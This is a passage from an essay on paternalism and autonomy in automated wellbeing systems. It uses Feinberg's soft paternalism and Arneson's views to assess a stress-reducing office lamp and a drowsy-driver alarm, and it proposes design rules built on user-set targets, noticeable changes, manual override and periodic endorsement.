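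Making autonomy part of wellbeing doesn't protect it from being traded away, because enough calm could still make up for its loss. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, therefore warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize and wants people to control how their own wellbeing is defined. By contrast, *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' wellbeing, notes that people who choose freely, guided only by self-interest, don't necessarily do well, and cites research linking attention to oneself with depression and anxiety. The two papers are compatible, since people can benefit from advice they are free to ignore.

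### Intervening only when a choice isn't voluntary

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, Arneson's main opponent, looked for a position between the strict limit and open trading. He thought each person is sovereign over her own life, because "it belongs to [her] and to no one else", but that this sovereignty protects only choices that are voluntary enough. A choice is less voluntary when made under threat, by mistake, through bad reasoning or in an emotional state that prevents clear thought. How voluntary it must be depends on how severe and irreversible the possible harm is. Feinberg wrote mainly about criminal law, but people now apply his view, known as soft paternalism, more widely.

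In Mill's example of soft paternalism, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and you can't warn him because you don't speak his language. You may hold him back until you find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, you must let him. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's 1971 formulation, under which the state may interfere only with substantially nonvoluntary conduct, or temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary.

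The manager should ask the woman before trying to relieve her stress, even if the stress isn't voluntary, because she is sitting a few metres away and speaks his language. The equivalent of holding the man back is to ask, "You seem tense. Do you want the light turned down?" Once she has answered, he has no further reason to interfere.

He also can't argue that she is too stressed to decide. On Feinberg's scale, a choice whose worst result is a tense afternoon needs to be only minimally voluntary. Without this sliding standard, soft paternalism would be dangerous in an office, because any system that detects stress could override people's wishes on the basis of its own readings.

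Arneson thinks voluntariness alone shouldn't decide whether a choice is protected from interference. People can make a long series of carefully considered choices that each end in disaster, while others live very well on impulse. Some people are impulsive by character and approve of being so. If what matters is how people's lives go, it seems arbitrary to protect a choice completely when it is just above the threshold of voluntariness but not at all when it is just below.

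### One system, three versions

The table applies the four positions to the system that lowers the woman's score by 10%. In the version where she was told, the manager has explained the system but hasn't asked whether she wants it.

| Position | She doesn't know | She was told | She chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade autonomy against benefit | Wrong unless secrecy adds more than it costs her | Depends on how much it helps and how easily she can refuse | Right if it helps her |
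| Treat autonomy as a limit | Wrong | Wrong until she agrees | Permissible even if it does little good |
| Count autonomy as part of wellbeing | A loss she can't feel | A loss if she feels controlled | Good for her twice over |
| Intervene only if her choice isn't voluntary | Wrong, because he could have asked | Wrong until she agrees | Permissible if she understood the choice |

All four positions favour letting her choose, and none gives much support to secrecy when the benefit is this small. A manager can therefore decide what to do about an office lamp without deciding which position is right.

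The positions differ more when she chooses badly. Suppose she sets the target very low, becomes too relaxed to prepare for meetings, and is about to lose a promotion. Someone who weighs autonomy against benefit could justify raising the target without telling her. A strict antipaternalist would leave it alone. A soft paternalist would point out the connection in case she hasn't noticed it, then respect her decision. Telling her first also makes sense under the other positions, because it might solve the problem without overriding her choice.

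Feinberg's position would be the same even if the woman would later be grateful. Arneson gives the example of young people who choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers usually regret it. Their older selves would welcome a ban, but for Feinberg the present self has authority over the future one. So a manager who secretly lowers the woman's stress can't justify it by getting her approval at the end of the month.

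### The drowsy driver

Higher stakes change the verdicts. Imagine a lorry driver whose eyelids are drooping, and a system that can sound an alarm, blow cold air or bring the lorry to a stop. The system will sometimes be wrong, so the person who favours trading needs to know how often it must be right. If a correct intervention does b units of good and an unnecessary one does c units of harm, including the annoyance of being overruled, intervening is worthwhile when

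p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (b + c)

where p is the chance that the alarm is correct. For the lamp, b and c might both be 1, so more than half the alarms would have to be correct. The fairly good stress detector described earlier managed only 31%. For the driver, b might be 1,000 and c might be 1. An alarm would then be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. In practice the threshold would have to be higher, because drivers ignore or disable alarms that are nearly always false.

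On a public road, the other positions also allow the system to intervene, because the driver could kill somebody else, and personal sovereignty has never included a right to do that. A proper test of the positions has him alone on an empty private road. A strict antipaternalist would let him carry on if he knows he is sleepy. A soft paternalist can wake him, since nobody who nods off at the wheel has chosen to. If he then insists on driving, the soft paternalist has to judge whether a man that tired is thinking clearly enough to risk his life. Because death is irreversible, Feinberg's standard for voluntary choice is at its highest here, and stopping the lorry until he has rested could be justified.

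This doesn't justify every system that fights drowsiness. A haulage company could use cold air to keep a driver on the road for another two hours. That would help it meet its delivery schedule, but might put the driver in more danger than an alarm that got him to stop and sleep. The argument also doesn't justify an employer cooling a sleepy office worker, even if the worker's eyelid readings match the driver's, because the worker's sleepiness puts nobody in danger.

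### What each design rule costs

These arguments support four rules for a system like the woman's: the person sets the target, changes are noticeable and reversible, manual controls always override the system, and the system periodically asks whether the person endorses its effects. No trial seems to have measured how much each rule reduces the system's effectiveness, so the effect has to be estimated from related evidence and simple arithmetic.

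Letting the woman set the target can leave her worse off if she chooses badly. For example, she may get less focus if she asks only for focus than if she also asks for recovery, as in the small MIT trial. The designer could show her that result and suggest the combined target. This rule has the widest support because people on every side favour letting her choose, though those willing to trade autonomy for wellbeing would drop it if people's choices turned out badly enough. The employer loses more than she does, because he can no longer choose alertness on her behalf.

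Making changes noticeable may weaken their effect, as Fairclough's help window and the orange light in *DeLight* suggest. If openness reduced the improvement in the woman's score from 10% to 7%, those who see autonomy as a limit would accept that loss or a larger one, while those who weigh autonomy against wellbeing would want to know the size of the loss first. The effects of a change also have to be reversible, as well as the equipment's settings. Turning a lamp back to white takes a second, but it doesn't restore the half hour of sleep that people lost under one of the lighting schedules. A designer should therefore begin with small changes and check how people sleep the following night before making larger ones.

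Manual control reduces the woman's measured wellbeing only when she overrides an adjustment that would have helped. If she overrides one adjustment in five, and those would have helped as much as the rest, the average improvement falls from 10% to 8%. If she mostly overrides false alarms, she loses almost nothing. The rule is meaningless if the software counts her overrides as errors and gradually works around them. She also needs to be able to pause all adjustments for an afternoon without giving a reason.

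This rule needs an exception for the driver. A soft paternalist would let him silence a false alarm but not switch off the system while he is falling asleep, and on a public road even a strict antipaternalist would agree. The exception should depend on the danger. If it depended on the software's confidence, every office system with a good detector would qualify.

Asking a user to endorse the system's adjustments takes time and produces some careless answers. It may also end adjustments that were working, if she judges them unfairly. It would be better to ask whether she approves of how her days have changed than only whether she feels calmer, since she could feel calmer because she has stopped making difficult calls. Someone who trades autonomy against wellbeing would treat her approval as evidence of benefit, while Feinberg would treat it as permission to continue, which can't excuse anything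 the system did before she first agreed.

| Rule | Likely cost | Who would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| The person sets the target | Some people choose a target that serves them badly | Those who trade, if the choices are bad enough |
| Changes are noticeable and reversible | A weaker effect and slower learning | Those who trade, if secrecy helps a great deal |
| Manual control always wins | Some useful adjustments don't happen | Soft paternalists and those who trade, in an emergency |
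| The system asks for endorsement | Interruptions, and some good adjustments end | Those who trade, if asking does more harm than good |

The rules also seem to fit together in existing designs. When Akhtar scored interactive systems on how well they support reflection, those that let people set the pace scored much higher, even after he allowed for the type of system. But he judged the designs without measuring their users, so his scores can't show that slower or more open systems improve anyone's life.

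A designer who could adopt only one of the rules should choose the one that makes the changes noticeable, even though it is probably the most likely to weaken them. Manual control is cheap to add, and people rarely object to an off switch, but the woman can't override a lamp that she doesn't know is responding to her. Nor can she choose its target or endorse its effects.
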